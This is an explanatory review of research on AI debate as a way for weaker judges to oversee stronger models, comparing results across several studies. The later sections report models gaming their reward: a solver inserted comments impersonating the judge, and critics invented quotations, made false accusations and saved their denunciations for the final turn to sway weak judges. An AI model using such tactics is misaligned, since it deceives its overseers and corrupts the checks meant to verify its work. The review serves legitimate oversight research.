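The model judge's 76% and the 77.7% that Anthropic's judge reached at the end of training are not directly comparable because the judges answered different kinds of questions. Khan and colleagues used only hard questions and removed any that readers had found ambiguous, while Radhakrishnan's questions probably included easier ones.

Anthropic's blind judges scored 67%, while Khan and colleagues' scored 48%, which is no better than guessing. Debate therefore added about 11 points in Anthropic's experiment and 28 in Khan and colleagues'. Even these gains don't reliably show which method was better, because the debaters and judges were different models and only Anthropic's judge had trained on correct answers.

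### Whether persuasion helps the truth

Radhakrishnan had hoped the judge would become more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but found no strong effect. Khan and colleagues found one using 20 debaters, which they made from four language models with best-of-N sampling and a method in which a debater revises its argument after criticism. They gave each debater an Elo rating based on a tournament. Each debater also debated a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

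Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became stronger overall. The result held when the judge was a different model from the one that selected the arguments. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

The two projects may have reached different results because they compared different ranges of debaters. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than anything else, so part of their trend reflects differences between weaker and stronger models. Radhakrishnan's debaters were all versions of Claude 2. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level.

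They also point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of the consultants defend the wrong answer, so a judge that always agrees is right exactly half the time. This helps explain the model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy, and it means debate was compared with a weak baseline. The human judges' ten-point advantage from debate is better evidence that debate helps.

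### The objection to the abstract

When the researchers announced the paper on LessWrong, one reader liked it but thought the abstract overstated the results. The abstract said that debate consistently helped people and models answer questions, without mentioning that the experiment used a single dataset and gave the debaters information the judge lacked. The reader also wanted the paper to be more open about negative results elsewhere.

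One of the researchers agreed that hidden-passage debate was a narrow test, with properties that might not carry over to future uses, and promised to add caveats. In the abstract of the conference version, the claim begins with "On the QuALITY comprehension task". The researcher also said the team had first tried debate on other datasets, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and it had not worked. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, models assigned to argue for the wrong answer often conceded.

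The reply included an unpublished result relevant to Anthropic's use of a model as the judge. The team had asked GPT-4 to judge the transcripts of NYU's human debates, and it agreed with the human judges much more often in debate than in consultancy. This gives some support to Bowman's view that models can stand in for people during training. However, people were more accurate than model judges in every format that Khan and colleagues tested.

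### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Training can teach a model new arguments, including new ways to mislead, whereas best-of-N sampling can only select from arguments the model already tends to write. In September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues published the first study in which training debaters clearly made a judge more accurate.

The researchers first trained their debater, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, to imitate transcripts from earlier studies, and then had it debate itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from both and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence from the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judges' verdicts from the NYU study and from Khan and colleagues' study. The debater's reward did not depend on the correct answers.

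The accuracy of Arnesen and colleagues' judge rose by 4 percentage points on 433 held-out questions. Anthropic's judge had improved by 4.6 points, but that judge was being trained on correct answers at the time. Arnesen and colleagues' judge never trained on the new debater's speeches, so its improvement had to come from changes in the speeches. By the end of the debater's training, its speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words as at the start.

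The debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 between the original judge and an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants trained without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to one judge.

The study's baselines help explain why the judge was no more accurate after two rounds of debate than after one. A judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading two opposing consultants side by side, and 77% after a debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the evidence for both answers, which Anthropic's single-essay format also allowed.

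### Beyond reading comprehension

It was still unclear whether debate would help when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Arnesen and colleagues report that Kenton, Siegel and others, in the 2024 study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found similar benefits in reading comprehension but could not replicate them on other kinds of tasks.

More capable models have since done better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics without hiding any information. One model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct. Debate made the judge significantly more accurate than consultancy did in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The gain was about 11 points when Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged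 Gemini 3.1 Pro on logic puzzles. There was no significant gain when Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B judged a larger Qwen model's code.

The weakest judges summarized the arguments without checking them, or made basic arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check. Even the stronger judges tended to follow the critic, and did much worse when the critic was wrong. Rebuttals again added little. The critic could also agree with the solution, and a commenter objected that this made the setup closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not test whether a critic would learn to exploit the judge.

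### Debate training in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. As solver, the model wrote a solution, and as critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

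This is closer to the 2018 proposal than Anthropic's experiment was, because the solver chooses its own answer. The criterion for success also differs, since Radhakrishnan measured whether the judge picked the right answer, while Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted the solver to give more right answers.

Trained to convince the judge without a critic, the solver reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out problems. With a critic it reached 74.7%, and a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

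(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had started to fall, so they would need a method that does not depend on stopping at the right moment.

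The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The problem was worse with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before answering. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters, and it easily swayed the judge.

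Giving the solver a rebuttal helped the weakened judge stay accurate for longer, and the solver's accuracy also improved. A rebuttal had no benefit with the normal judge. This suggests that Anthropic's single-essay format could be more limiting when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

A smaller project, described on LessWrong in July 2026, had run into a similar problem. Its researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the fixed judge. The solver's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, though less than when the model trained on correct answers. In the version with a rebuttal, however, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after about 50 steps.

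The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In many debates it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver kept improving anyway, apparently because a better solution still had a better chance of surviving. Each condition had a single training run. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning.

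Evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. By their account, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a mild version of the adversarial test that Radhakrishnan had proposed. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. A model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

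The judge stayed fixed in both mathematics projects, so it could not learn to resist the critic's tactics in the way Anthropic's judge apparently learned to resist the stock phrases. But training the judge this way requires correct answers, and where those are available, developers can train a model on them directly and have less need for debate. A word limit doesn't require correct answers, but it prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Radhakrishnan's proposed test with a frozen judge would help show whether a judge trained on known answers can resist new tricks on other questions.

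### Anthropic's later statements

Anthropic has published little about debate since the update. In January 2025, its Alignment Science team included debate in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, citing Khan and colleagues among others. The team said it would be excited to see more work of this kind, but explained that the recommendations were not a list of Anthropic's active projects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) deals with scalable oversight through a different method, in which a weak model helps train a stronger one. No title or summary in the index of Anthropic's alignment research blog up to July 2026 mentions debate. A comment below the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* mentioned a possible full paper, with no date set, but none seems to have appeared.
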